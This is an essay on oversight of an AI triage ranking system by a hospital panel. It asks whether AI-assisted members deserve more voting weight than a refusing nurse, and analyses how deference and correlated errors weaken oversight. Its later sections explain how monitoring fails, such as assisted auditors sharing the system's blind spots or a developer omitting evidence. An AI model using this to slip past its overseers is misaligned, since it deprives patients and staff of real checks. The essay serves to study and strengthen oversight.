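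The physician and the engineer may also have a stake in AI itself. If their speed and reputation at work depend on the assistant, they have some reason to want the hospital to keep trusting AI, and a damaging finding about one system could make managers suspicious of others. The nurse has a stake too, since the ranking system could take over part of his job. These interests are a poor reason to ignore anyone's vote, but a better reason not to give assisted members extra weight, since that would systematically favour one side's interests.

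Jefferson and colleagues consider a similar danger, that an enhanced elite could get better at manipulating politics for its own benefit. They reply that a government could distribute enhancements more evenly, and that an elite's interests often overlap with everyone else's, for example when it campaigns for better economic management. Interests on the panel also overlap up to a point. Nobody wants the system to miss heart attacks, but staff and patients may well disagree about how much a shorter queue is worth.

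Whoever decides what counts as competence also has power. Brennan admits that a governing party could use voter exams to exclude its opponents. Similarly, an AI developer could persuade hospitals to give extra weight only to overseers trained on its own assistant, and so help choose the people who judge its products.

### When everyone has access and some refuse

Suppose the hospital buys licences for all five members and trains them properly. The patient representatives accept, but the nurse still refuses. The assisted members' advantage is then no longer due to the hospital's budget, which, for a supporter of the competence position, removes most of what was unfair about unequal weight. Mill's examinations were open to anyone, and Brennan stresses that almost everyone could pass a voter exam with enough effort. On this view, if the nurse judges less accurately without the assistant, he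 could close the gap whenever he liked, and patients shouldn't get worse decisions because of his preference.

Under the competence position, the nurse's weight still depends on how well he judges. If he does as well as his colleagues on cases with known outcomes, he should get equal weight, and an assisted member who does badly should get less. Giving members more weight simply for using the assistant would therefore contradict the argument from competence.

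Giavazzi (2024), in *Political Equality and Epistemic Constraints on Voting*, offers a way to hold overseers to a standard without ranking them. He argues that people in a shared practice owe one another a responsible effort. Someone who helps his housemates clean but does it carelessly has to answer to them, even if he isn't the worst cleaner. On this view, voters owe one another reasonable care in forming their judgments, and an institution may enforce this with modest requirements that exclude nobody permanently. The nurse seems to have met that obligation by reading 200 records. But he would fall short if he refused to look at the thirty doubtful rankings his colleagues had found, since he could examine those without using the assistant himself.

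The remaining difficulty is that weighting votes may pressure people to accept enhancement. Danaher argues that enhancement isn't coercive because it is an offer. He defines coercion as involving a threat to make someone worse off than they already are unless they do something they otherwise wouldn't, and a person who declines an offer of enhancement is no worse off than before. That defence doesn't carry over to weighted votes. The nurse has one vote in five today, and if the hospital reduces its weight because he judges less accurately without the assistant, he loses influence he already had. Raising the weight of everyone else's votes instead would have much the same effect, because influence on a panel is relative.

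A supporter could reply that the hospital already restricts what staff may do if they refuse necessary training, and that nobody has a right to keep a particular share of power over patients. That may justify the pressure if the difference in accuracy is large and well established. But it also leaves the competence position with no obvious limit on how much influence refusers could lose. As aids improve, the gap between users and refusers could grow until a refuser's vote counts for almost nothing. The philosopher Daniel Wikler has asked whether a sufficiently enhanced majority could justify restricting the civil liberties of everyone else.

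## The case for equal standing, including for people who refuse

Defenders of equal standing can accept that some panel members judge better than others, and even that they do so because of the AI assistant, but they deny that better judgment brings greater authority. If they are right, the nurse keeps his full vote no matter how good the assistants become.

### From expert to boss

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better therefore has the right to rule. He objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

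It would be foolish to settle a diagnosis by a vote, but medicine is not a counterexample, because a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. A brilliant surgeon who operates on someone against their will wrongs that person even if the operation succeeds. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise is enough. The patients the ranking system would sort are in a similar position, because nobody asks them on arrival whether they accept the panel's authority.

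Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one religion is true, and its followers therefore know best what the law should be. If knowledge gave authority, they would be entitled to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that religion. Estlund thinks they are not entitled to rule the doubters, because the doubters don't accept that the followers know best, and this matters even though the doubters are mistaken.

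If every doubt counted, a single fanatic could veto any government, so Estlund requires a justification of political power to be acceptable only to all "qualified" points of view. He disqualifies some views, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule others, but leaves open which others to disqualify. A view can qualify even if it is false. Estlund says that even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it doesn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

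### The augmented overseer's claim

Suppose the assistant does make the physician a better judge, and she asks for a second vote for that reason. Under Estlund's requirement, her justification must be acceptable to every qualified point of view among the people subject to the panel's decisions.

The nurse doesn't accept it, because he distrusts an assistant that runs on the developer's own model. The patient representatives may have the demographic worry that Estlund raised against Mill, since only hospital staff have licences. We have supposed that all three are wrong about who judges better. But a sensible and well-meaning person could have these doubts, so they qualify. The physician's superior judgment, though real, therefore can't justify the second vote.

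She can still use that judgment to try to persuade the others, for example by showing them thirty doubtful rankings and explaining what went wrong in each. Estlund has no objection to that.

Someone with an implant that greatly improved her reasoning might say that others would see she was right if they had the implant too. Perhaps they would, but people who have refused the implant can't check her claim without getting one. The same problem arises when a religious believer tells people who have refused to convert that they would see the truth if they did.

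Estlund uses the example of a coin toss to show that fairness alone can't explain why democratic decisions bind people. If the panel tossed a coin, its members would have equal influence over the result, because none of them would have any. But we also expect the procedure to be better than chance at finding good answers. On Estlund's view, which he calls epistemic proceduralism, a decision has authority because of the procedure that produced it, and the procedure can give it that authority partly because it tends to get things right.

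His model is the jury. A jailer may not free a convict because he thinks the jury made a mistake, and a vigilante may not punish someone whom a jury has acquitted. The verdict binds them even when it is wrong, but it would not if the jurors had ignored the evidence or drawn the verdict from a hat. The nurse's equal standing therefore comes with a duty to read the material before voting, because a panel whose members voted without reading anything would have a weak claim to anyone's obedience, even if their votes counted equally.

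### When unequal votes would do much better

In the earlier illustration, weighting the votes raised the panel's chance of being right by about one percentage point. Few people would mind giving that up for equality, but more might object if assisted members were right 99% of the time and the equal panel 75%.

In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, Estlund (2019) compares epistocracy with paternalism, which he defines broadly as interfering with people's choices to improve them. An adult usually has a right to make her own mistakes, even when somebody else would choose better for her. But under what Estlund calls the competence gap proviso, interference may be justified if a person falls below some threshold of competence and the interference would prevent sufficiently serious mistakes. Young children often meet both conditions, but a competent adult does not fall below the threshold merely because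 someone more competent is available.

The political counterpart is a right against what Estlund calls asymmetrical subjection, in which one person has legal power over another who lacks the same power over them. If a town gives some residents two votes on speed limits, those residents gain power over neighbours who must obey the same limits. Extra votes on street names would also be unequal, but they might not give anyone power over anyone else. A decision about how long people wait for emergency care is more like one about speed limits.

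Estlund points out that the comparison supports equal votes less strongly than it seems to, because a vote is partly a power over other people. A man who manages his savings badly mostly harms himself, but a panel member who votes badly may harm thousands of patients. A person's claim to an equal vote may therefore be easier to override than their claim to run their own life. Democracies also already accept a competence threshold, since they don't let young children vote, so their defenders have to explain why it should stay roughly where it is.

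Estlund leaves them a possible reply. When a democracy makes people wear seat belts for their own good, it interferes with their choices, but they all had an equal say in the law. So the exceptions we allow to the right against paternalism are not exceptions to political equality, and the right to equality might be the more robust of the two.

Estlund also applies the challenge to his own theory, asking why acceptability to all qualified views, many of them mistaken, should matter so much that a society should forgo much better and more just decisions. He sees two possible answers, which can be combined. Equality may matter more than the improvement, or equal procedures may perform well enough that the loss is small. He says that democrats have to answer the challenge, but he doesn't say that it is unanswerable.

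On this version, equal standing depends partly on the facts. Suppose equal panels kept approving systems that missed hundreds of heart attacks, while assisted specialists caught the problem every time. The nurse's doubts would be a poor reason to let that continue, and they would be harder to hold reasonably because anyone could look at the deaths. The difficult case for Estlund is one where the specialists have a large advantage but nobody can demonstrate it to the people who doubt it.

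### Objections to the acceptability requirement

Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that the requirement doesn't rule out every argument for rule by experts, and that Estlund considers too few of the plausible ones. An argument based on the hospital example might meet the requirement. Suppose all five members agree in advance on a test in which each judges 500 old cases and the hospital compares their answers with what happened to the patients. If the physician does far better than the nurse, the nurse can't easily dismiss the result, because he helped design the test.

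A supporter of Estlund could reply that the test measures only how well people predict which patients will deteriorate, and that it has force on the panel because everyone agreed to it. That seems right, but it implies that the requirement may permit unequal weight when the question is factual and everyone accepts the test.

Lippert-Rasmussen's own argument against rule by experts is that the choice of procedure can change the available options. Non-experts who choose imperfectly from a good set of options may do better than experts who choose perfectly from a bad one. For example, the hospital's nurses might agree to confirm every ranking by hand only if nurses had an equal say in approving the system. An equal panel could then deploy the system with that safeguard. A panel controlled by the physician and the engineer could only deploy it without the safeguard or reject it, and even the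 better of those choices might be worse for patients. This gives a practical reason for equality, but only where equality improves the options.

Another common criticism is that nobody has found a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. Among refusers, a nurse who distrusts an assistant because of who made it seems clearly to hold a qualified view, while one who thinks it is reading his thoughts does not. Many refusers would fall somewhere between these two, and whoever draws the line decides whether their objections count.

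### Recognising the expert

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, tries to reject rule by experts without relying on acceptability. He argues that an expert's authority benefits the person who has to obey it by compensating for that person's unreliability. For example, if someone has a heart attack on a plane and a doctor on board can't perform the resuscitation himself, another passenger should follow the doctor's instructions because this gives the victim a better chance.

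This works only if the passenger is better at recognising a doctor than at resuscitating people. If he is equally bad at both, he may obey an impostor and gain nothing. Viehoff calls this the identifiability condition. Political authority must also meet a convergence condition, which is that most people must be able to identify the same expert, because a community can't follow a different set of laws for each citizen.

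Viehoff thinks these conditions are very unlikely to be met together in politics. He says that someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. Moral judgments have no such separate test. People can judge someone's record on moral questions only by relying on their own considered views of those questions. Panel members who disagree about how long a frail patient should wait will therefore tend to pick different people as experts on waiting times.

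Viehoff expects that an arrangement would decay if people obeyed anyone with some recognisable mark, such as a certificate in using an approved AI assistant, without asking what the mark is for. Authority brings money and respect, so people have a reason to acquire the mark without the expertise. Those who obey them won't notice that the expertise is missing, because they never understood why the mark mattered.

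Viehoff's account does not depend on equality. He says that even a society of slaveholders would have to meet the identifiability condition before it could base a master's authority on expertise. That makes the argument harder to reject, but it also protects refusers less, because it would no longer hold if people could reliably agree on who the expert is, as they often can on factual questions. Viehoff allows that if citizens had decided democratically to limit the spread of a disease, the government's chief scientist might have authority over how to do it. By the same reasoning, a panel that had already agreed how many missed heart attacks it would tolerate might be bound to accept the physician's count.

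### Could an enhanced majority restrict everyone else?

The arguments so far concern power over shared decisions, while Wikler's question about an enhanced majority concerns people's control over their own lives. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Future Incompetence* quotes his argument at length. He begins with people with mild or moderate intellectual disabilities, who manage well on certain farms and don't seem dull to themselves. When they move to the city they become incompetent, although their minds haven't changed, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. Society then supervises them and takes away some of their rights to protect them.

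Wikler denies that anyone has an inalienable right to self-determination that would forbid every arrangement unfavourable to less talented people. He then imagines an enhanced majority that arranges society to suit its own abilities, so that people with ordinary minds can't cope. He concludes that the majority would be entitled to take away those people's rights, presumably for humanitarian reasons.

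Something similar could happen to the nurse on a small scale. Suppose the developer sends the panel a 60-page report, which any member can read in an evening. Once most members have assistants, it starts sending 6,000 pages, and nobody complains because the assistants can summarise them. The nurse reads as well as he ever did, but he can no longer do the job. If the hospital dismissed him as incompetent, it would be relying on a change it had allowed.

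A liberal reply to Wikler is that competence is a threshold rather than a scale. People need enough understanding and self-control to direct their own lives, and everyone who has enough has the same liberties. On a scale, every increase in ability would strengthen a person's claim to liberty, and someone far enough ahead could take charge of those behind. Classical liberals treat competence as a threshold. They allow competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but they don't allow a Nobel laureate to manage the savings of an average adult. Like the laureate, members of an enhanced majority would be further above the threshold, but ordinary adults would still be above it too.

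Wikler could answer that the threshold for competence depends on what life demands, as his farm example suggests, so an ordinary adult could fall below it without changing. The liberal then has to say that directing one's own life is different from coping with whatever the majority has built. When people can't cope, the majority should help them before it restricts them, as a court does when it provides an interpreter rather than a guardian for a defendant who doesn't speak its language.

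This reply is persuasive as long as help works. If ordinary people could no longer foresee the most serious consequences of their choices, even with good explanations and simpler options, a liberal would have to permit some protection for them, as for anyone else in that condition. The reply refutes the claim that greater intelligence is enough to justify control, but it can't rule out every future Wikler has in mind.

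### Moral status above the human level

The liberal reply assumes that enhanced and ordinary people would have the same moral status. McMahan (2009) questions this in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*. He imagines "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the most developed animals, and asks how readily we could justify sacrificing one of them.

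Suppose we may kill an innocent person only if that is the only way to save about a thousand other innocent people from being murdered. McMahan finds it not implausible that it might be permissible to kill an ordinary person to save only 900 supra-persons. Killing a supra-person might require saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000.

Such a view need not make moral status rise with every gain in ability. There might be a second threshold, with all ordinary people equal below it and all supra-persons equal above it. Buchanan objected that adding to the capacities that make someone a person would produce an enhanced person, not a new kind of being. People already differ greatly in how well they reason, and few of us rank their moral status accordingly.

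McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about mere increases in existing capacities. But he thinks several enhancements together might produce a new capacity, much as human self-consciousness seems to have emerged from simpler capacities in animals. For example, a supra-person might experience another individual's mental states directly while reflecting on them from her own point of view. He finds the idea of a single threshold, with all of us safely above it, "too congenial to be true", but he concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

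No existing aid comes close to this. McMahan is also asking who may be sacrificed, not who may give orders. We could have stronger reasons not to kill a supra-person and still have no duty to obey her.

### Refusing when other people bear the risk

Writers on neurotechnology often defend a right they call cognitive liberty. *On Neurorights* describes this as the right to use technology to alter one's own mental states and the right to refuse to do so. If the hospital wanted to stimulate the nurse's brain to keep him alert, cognitive liberty would protect him, but it is less clear that it would protect his place on the panel.

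People sometimes refuse for bad reasons. Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, imagines a liberal democracy where genetic enhancements are safe, beneficial and affordable, but many people reject them. Some distrust the government that regulates the technology or the companies that sell it. Others believe nature is benign, or fear a loss more than they value an equal gain. Bognar compares them to people who refused mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, and suggests that motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they want to believe, explains part of the resistance. The state in his example may persuade, nudge or pay people to accept enhancement, but it doesn't force anyone to.

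Bognar assumes that these refusers are wrong about the benefits. At least on Estlund's view, that mistake doesn't remove their political standing, because being wrong about a technology is neither crazy nor vicious. Reducing their votes would also be dangerous in a polarised society like the one Bognar describes. People tend to trust the sources their own group trusts, so refusal could cluster in one political camp, and reducing refusers' votes would then take power mainly from that camp.

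But an overseer's refusal affects other people. The nurse's decision to keep a drug out of his body is mostly his own business, but his decision to judge, without help, a system that will sort thousands of patients also concerns those patients. A bus driver with poor eyesight may refuse to wear glasses, but he can't then insist on driving the bus. The company can respect his refusal and still protect the passengers by giving the route to someone else.

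Estlund's theory of normative consent supports a similar distinction. He thinks an institution can have authority over people who never consented to it if refusing would have been wrong, but he does not extend this to invasive acts. So even if the nurse was wrong to refuse a stimulant that would have helped him save lives, the hospital could not treat him as though he had agreed to swallow it.

Glasses restore ordinary vision, whereas augmentation takes people beyond their usual level. Employers may sometimes require unusual ability, as a hospital does when it hires surgeons, but the requirement should concern the work rather than the aid. If an overseer needs to catch nine dangerous rankings out of ten, the hospital can test for that and let candidates reach the standard however they like. If a nurse passes unaided, the hospital has no reason to demand that he use an assistant. If he fails,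 it should find out whether more time or a second reader would be enough. He would lose the post for refusing only if he still fell short, and patients could readily accept that reason.

### A refusal, a vote and a post

A person can have a right to refuse augmentation without having a right to every job that augmentation would help him do. His right to vote on AI policy is separate from both.

The right to refuse rests on a person's control over his own mind and body, so it is strongest against implants, brain stimulation and drugs. Being told to consult a program at work is less intrusive. The right therefore gives the nurse weaker grounds for refusing the assistant, although he may have other good reasons.

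People are entitled to vote on AI policy because it will govern their lives. They might vote on whether emergency departments should use AI rankings at all, or on which harms a hospital must avoid even if that means longer queues. Above a basic threshold of competence, this entitlement does not depend on how well they can audit a model or whether they use an AI assistant.

Viehoff distinguishes having a duty to obey an expert because of her expertise from appointing her to an office that already has authority. He doubts that expertise entitles anyone to an office. He observes that the fastest runner deserves a prize, but this doesn't tell us which prize. Still, the people choosing an officeholder have some reason to prefer a reliable candidate, and they may act on it even if the public can't tell which candidate is more reliable. They must weigh that reason against the value of making decisions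 as equals. Viehoff suspects that equality should generally take priority if the office gets its authority from equal procedures.

Someone who refuses enhancement could therefore lose the job of checking a model's output but keep a full vote on the rules that checkers apply. They should also have a vote on the standard for the job. If enhanced overseers set that standard alone, they could keep raising it until only enhanced people qualified.

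The hospital panel is a hard case because its members use the same vote to detect errors and to decide whose wait may grow longer. If they only detected errors, the hospital could fairly replace a nurse who failed a detection test. But removing him would also take away his say in whose wait may grow longer, which the test didn't cover.

### UNESCO on pressure to enhance

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which rejects both explicit and implicit coercion to use such technology. Under the Recommendation, workplace use must be strictly voluntary. Employers must consult workers and decide jointly with them, and each worker must opt in with free and informed consent and may opt out at any time. Rules on enhancement must not worsen social inequality or lead to discrimination.

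According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, the recommendation also asks states to prohibit any direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnological enhancement. It isn't legally binding, but it could become a starting point for binding laws.

If a hospital passed over staff for promotion because they refused to wear a headband meant to improve concentration, that would look like the pressure the recommendation condemns. The case is harder if the hospital never mentions the headband but requires overseers to pass a performance test that hardly anyone can pass without it. Staff who refuse the headband would still feel pressure to use it, but patients would have an interest in keeping the standard high. A government that adopted UNESCO's principles would have to decide whether losing a post because of such a test counts as coercion.

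The recommendation also covers only some forms of augmentation. UNESCO defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system, which includes headbands and implants but not a language model on a laptop. The nurse could appeal to the recommendation if he refused a headband, but not if he refused the AI assistant, which is the only aid anyone has offered him.

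## The case for overseers who are independent of the system

The nurse's refusal may be useful to the hospital, whether or not he has a right to refuse. An assistant that runs on the developer's own model may share the ranking system's blind spots, and someone who judges without the assistant may notice what the ranking system misses. On this view, an overseer is useful as a check only if her errors differ from the system's.

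### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In 2013 Danaher argued for enhancing jurors and voters, but he was much less hopeful by the time of *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. This can happen without a machine seizing power. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything unless the software gives them a route.

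Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. If a tax authority uses an algorithm to choose whom to investigate, people should be able to examine and challenge the factors it relies on, not just know its general purpose. This is often difficult because companies and governments keep those factors secret, because the software learned its rules from data, or because the result depends on many programs working together.

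He doubts that people should simply refuse such systems. An understaffed tax authority can use them to find evasion that its officials would miss, and careful design might make them less biased than the officials. But he finds problems with each way of keeping people involved. A right to human review achieves little if no human can follow the system, and if only specialists can, everyone else has to trust them. Modest enhancement, the kind he defended in 2013, might bring more people up to the level of today's most able, but even they could be unable to follow a process that sorts billions of data points.

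Another option is to give every citizen an AI assistant. Danaher objects that most people would depend on others to build it, and that the benefits of data analysis go mainly to whoever controls the data. He also notes that when humans and computers played chess as teams, top-ranked players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the computer too often. If government worked the same way, citizens with assistants would receive good advice without really taking part. Treating the assistant as part of the citizen's mind doesn't solve this problem for him, because he thinks participation requires conscious understanding, which a person doesn't get by relying on a calculator. He considers merging brains with computers speculative, and doubts that the individual moral agent would survive it.

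The most viable solution he finds is for the law to permit only systems that the most capable humans can review, and for enhancement to bring everyone else closer to their level. He is not confident that enhancement would arrive in time.

Deferring to the computer makes sense in chess, where the aim is to win and the computer plays better. An overseer's aim is to find the computer's mistakes, which she can't do by deferring to it. But Danaher's argument is mainly about understanding, and an engineer could understand the ranking system perfectly while sharing its blind spots. The case for independence therefore needs a separate argument, which can be made with simple arithmetic.

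### How an assisted overseer misses an error

Suppose the ranking system has placed a patient too low. The physician may defer to her assistant, with probability *c*, and the assistant may share the error, with probability *s*. Or she may judge for herself, with probability 1 − *c*, and miss the error anyway, with probability *m*. Her overall chance of missing it is:

*c*·*s* + (1 − *c*)·*m*

Suppose, for illustration, that an unassisted overseer misses 40% of the system's errors, while the physician misses only 20% when she judges for herself (*m* = 0.2), because the assistant has found the relevant records for her. If the assistant shares all of the system's errors (*s* = 1), she does worse than the unassisted overseer once she defers more than a quarter of the time. If it shares only 30% of them (*s* = 0.3), she does better however often she defers, since even if she always deferred she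 would miss only 30%.

So deference and shared errors cause harm in combination. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives the same two conditions for "epistemic monoculture", a loss of diversity in human forecasters' judgments. Different AI models must share biases, and people must absorb them. How often either happens is an empirical question.

Overseers can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own information with an AI's. The benefit depends on how capable the AI is, how much its information overlaps with hers, and whether she treats the overlap as fresh confirmation, a mistake called correlation neglect. In some conditions she does better with the AI than either would alone, and in others she does worse than she would without it. The physician would be double-counting evidence if she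 became more confident because the assistant agreed with the ranking system, when both had learned from the same flawed records.

### Why a second assisted overseer may add little

Now suppose two people review each ranking and either can stop it. An error gets through only if both miss it. The table uses the earlier figures, with *s* = 1, and assumes that assisted overseers use the same assistant and defer to it on the same cases.

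| Chance of deferring (*c*) | One assisted overseer misses | Two assisted overseers both miss | One assisted and one unassisted both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 14% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 28% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52% | 24% |

At *c* = 0.5, the two assisted overseers defer together half the time and then miss every error. In the other half they judge separately, and 4% of errors get past both, so the pair misses 52% of errors overall (50% + 2%). The mixed pair misses 24% (60% × 40%).

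That comparison is a little too easy, because at *c* = 0.5 the assisted overseer is also worse on her own. Suppose instead that *c* = 0.1 and the hospital buys a licence for a patient representative who has been reviewing rankings alongside the physician. Her own miss rate falls from 40% to 28%, but the pair's miss rate rises from 11% to 14%. With these numbers, an unassisted partner is the better choice once *c* exceeds about 6%, well below the level at which assistance makes anyone a worse judge individually. This complicates the advice drawn from Mulligan's work to equip the least competent members first. The hospital might do better to equip them with something other than the assistant the physician uses.

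The same problem arises in larger groups. If ρ is the correlation between any two overseers' errors, then *n* overseers are worth only this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine overseers with ρ = 0.5 therefore count as 1.8 independent ones. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) takes this formula from survey sampling and applies it to AI systems that audit other AI systems. As the group grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a very large group of auditors is worth no more than two independent ones. This limit matters in practice, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth about two independent votes.

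The formula describes how much a group's average error varies, not the chance that everyone misses the same fault. Ghanem and Al-Bander model that chance using a model from reliability engineering in which a common cause sometimes makes every auditor fail at once. Adding auditors can't reduce the chance of missing a fault below the chance of that common failure. In the hospital example at *c* = 0.5, a hundred assisted overseers who deferred together would miss half of the errors, while one unassisted overseer would miss 40%.

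### When agreement counts as evidence

Philosophers have made a similar point informally. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. An outsider who hears that a thousand followers agree with the guru learns nothing more about whether he is right. Goldman compares this to a rumour, which does not become more credible because another person repeats it.

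Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind these examples is not always true. A physician who looks for signs of trouble before accepting the assistant's verdict seems to add something even if she nearly always accepts it, because she might have objected. To tell the cases apart, the philosopher Zach Barnett proposes that if we could have predicted with certainty that two people would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's. We can predict this of the guru's followers, but not of a physician who really checks.

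An independent panel should therefore disagree fairly often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent about 61% of the time. By similar arithmetic, five independent panel members, each right 70% of the time, would be unanimous on only 17% of questions. So the hospital's three-to-two vote doesn't suggest that the panel is working badly, and a long run of unanimous votes would be more worrying.

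The size of the split still matters. In another of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only about 85% when the vote is eight to six.

### Errors that independent people share

The 24% figure for the mixed pair assumes that the two overseers' mistakes are unrelated, which is too optimistic because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the system's errors are easy to spot and half are hard. The unassisted overseer misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, while the assisted overseer misses 50% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones. Their averages are still 40% and 60%, but 27% of errors now get past both of them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a real example from breast screening, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are also difficult for AI.

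Human experts also share errors with one another. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, people working separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) answers the objection that it is therefore unfair to blame AI assistants for shared errors. He argues that an overseer's errors need to differ from those of the system she is checking, but not from other people's. He expects a human's errors to differ from an AI's more than another AI's would, because the human learned in a different way, but he says this has to be measured for each pair of overseer and system.

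People can also lose their independence by hearing someone else's verdict too early. In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, and some clinics hide the first reader's decision from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed records of 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed an estimated 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. The difference is modest, and other differences between clinics might explain part of it. Cancer detection did not clearly differ, perhaps because a further reader or a group settled disagreements. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch programme without that step, in which readers caught 83% of cancers when the first decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible,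 although more healthy women had biopsies when it was hidden. The nurse could lose some of his independence in the same way if the physician told him the assistant's verdict before he read the records, even if he never used the assistant himself.

The nurse's evidence could also compromise his independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit on who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. The nurse does well on shared components because he uses no AI. But the developer supplied all 40,000 rankings, and if it had left out an embarrassing month, neither his careful reading nor the physician's assistant would reveal the gap.

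### The cost in false alarms

If either overseer can stop a ranking, either can also stop a correct one by mistake. Suppose each wrongly objects to 10% of correct rankings. Two independent overseers would then stop 19% of correct rankings, while two who always objected to the same ones would stop only 10%. In an emergency department, a mistaken objection can move one patient up the queue and make another wait longer.

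*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows this drawback in practice. Two readers each examined 99,013 mammograms without seeing the other's decisions. The second reader recalled 612 women whom the first had not, and 82 of them had cancer. Cancer detection rose from 6.2 to 7.0 per thousand screenings, but more than six women without a detected cancer were recalled for each additional cancer found. Many people would accept that many extra recalls to find a cancer, but they might not accept them to catch a less serious harm.

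The hospital could reduce false alarms by stopping a ranking only when both overseers object, but this would remove the benefit of independence. At *c* = 0.5, the mixed pair would then let through more errors (76%) than the two assisted overseers (68%). Independence helps when one person's objection is enough to trigger a closer look. A compromise is to let either overseer send a case to a third person, as the English clinics do when their readers disagree.

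### When an overseer becomes an extension of the system

An overseer can use AI without becoming part of it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two ways of working with a system. In the first, the system only adds information, and the person could in principle have formed the same judgment by other means. In the second, the system shapes how she perceives the case or reasons about it, so her judgment could not have had the same content without it. They treat the difference as a matter of degree. They think effective oversight requires a capacity for assessment that is at least partly independent of the system, and that the second way of working weakens that capacity.

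In practice, a hospital could look for this with three questions.

The physician can test whether she would have reached another verdict alone by recording her verdict on a sample of cases before the assistant gives its answer. Among the cases where the two conflict, the share in which she switches to the assistant's answer estimates *c*. Switching is reasonable when the assistant is right, but it is a fault if she switches just as readily when the assistant is wrong. Ghanem suggests a related measure, which divides the rate at which a checker misses the system's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors planted independently. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. If the physician missed 60% of the ranking system's errors but only 30% of comparable errors that the hospital had planted, the ratio would be 2.

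The answer to this question can be falsely reassuring when an overseer has used a system for a long time. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care. Over time, its predictions reshape her sense of which patients are in danger, even when she overrides it. If she judged a case alone, she might reach the same verdict as the system because its predictions had already shaped her judgment. The hospital should therefore also compare her with similar colleagues who have never used the system.

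*Can the physician give reasons that the AI assistant did not supply?* If the assistant reports no problem and she agrees because "the age groups look similar", she may only be repeating its summary. If she explains that an older patient can have a heart attack without chest pain, and that she checked for such patients, she is using her own knowledge. Articulate people can invent reasons afterwards, so it is better to ask for hers before the assistant gives its own. It also helps to change a detail of the case so that her reason no longer applies. If she really relied on that reason, her verdict should change.

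One test is whether the physician notices when the AI changes. The hospital could tell its staff that it runs drills, and then use practice cases in which the assistant stops flagging patients over 80. If the physician also stops objecting about these patients and doesn't mention the change, she has no standard apart from the assistant's. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, since the clinician in intensive care might notice a new version at once because it differs from the old one, whose outlook she has absorbed.

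None of these tests has an agreed pass mark, and an overseer may pass on one kind of case but fail on another. The physician, for example, might think for herself about heart attacks but repeat whatever the assistant tells her about statistics.

### Independent but useless

One objection is that independence is useless without competence. Someone who objected to 60% of all rankings at random would be completely independent of the ranking system and would miss 40% of the errors, the same share as the unassisted overseer in the example. He would also object to 60% of the correct rankings. We therefore can't tell much about an overseer from her miss rate unless we also know how often she raises false alarms. Independence also doesn't give her the understanding and control that Gaube and colleagues require of an overseer.

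The objection succeeds against an overseer who can't tell good results from bad ones. But people can often recognise a bad result without understanding the system that produced it, as in Viehoff's example of the shoes. The nurse found the pattern among older patients without knowing how the ranking system works. His experience with patients gave him a standard that came from neither the system nor the assistant.

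People who can't judge the results directly may still have indirect evidence. Goldman considers a novice who must choose between two experts whose evidence he can't evaluate. The novice can look at their track records and interests, and watch whether one answers every objection while the other never does. The patient representatives could ask the developer why frail patients rank so low and see whether it gives an answer that the nurse can't rebut. Goldman warns that this evidence is easy to misread, since a practised speaker may seem better informed than she is.

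These replies become weaker as the work becomes harder to judge. If an AI system wrote a million lines of hospital software, the nurse could not find a subtle flaw by reading for a week, and the developer's answers might sound just as convincing if they were false. The panel would then need tools. Ghanem points out that independence need not come from a person. A simple program that counts how often patients of each age are ranked too low doesn't share a language model's assumptions, and the nurse could use it without adopting the model's view of the case.

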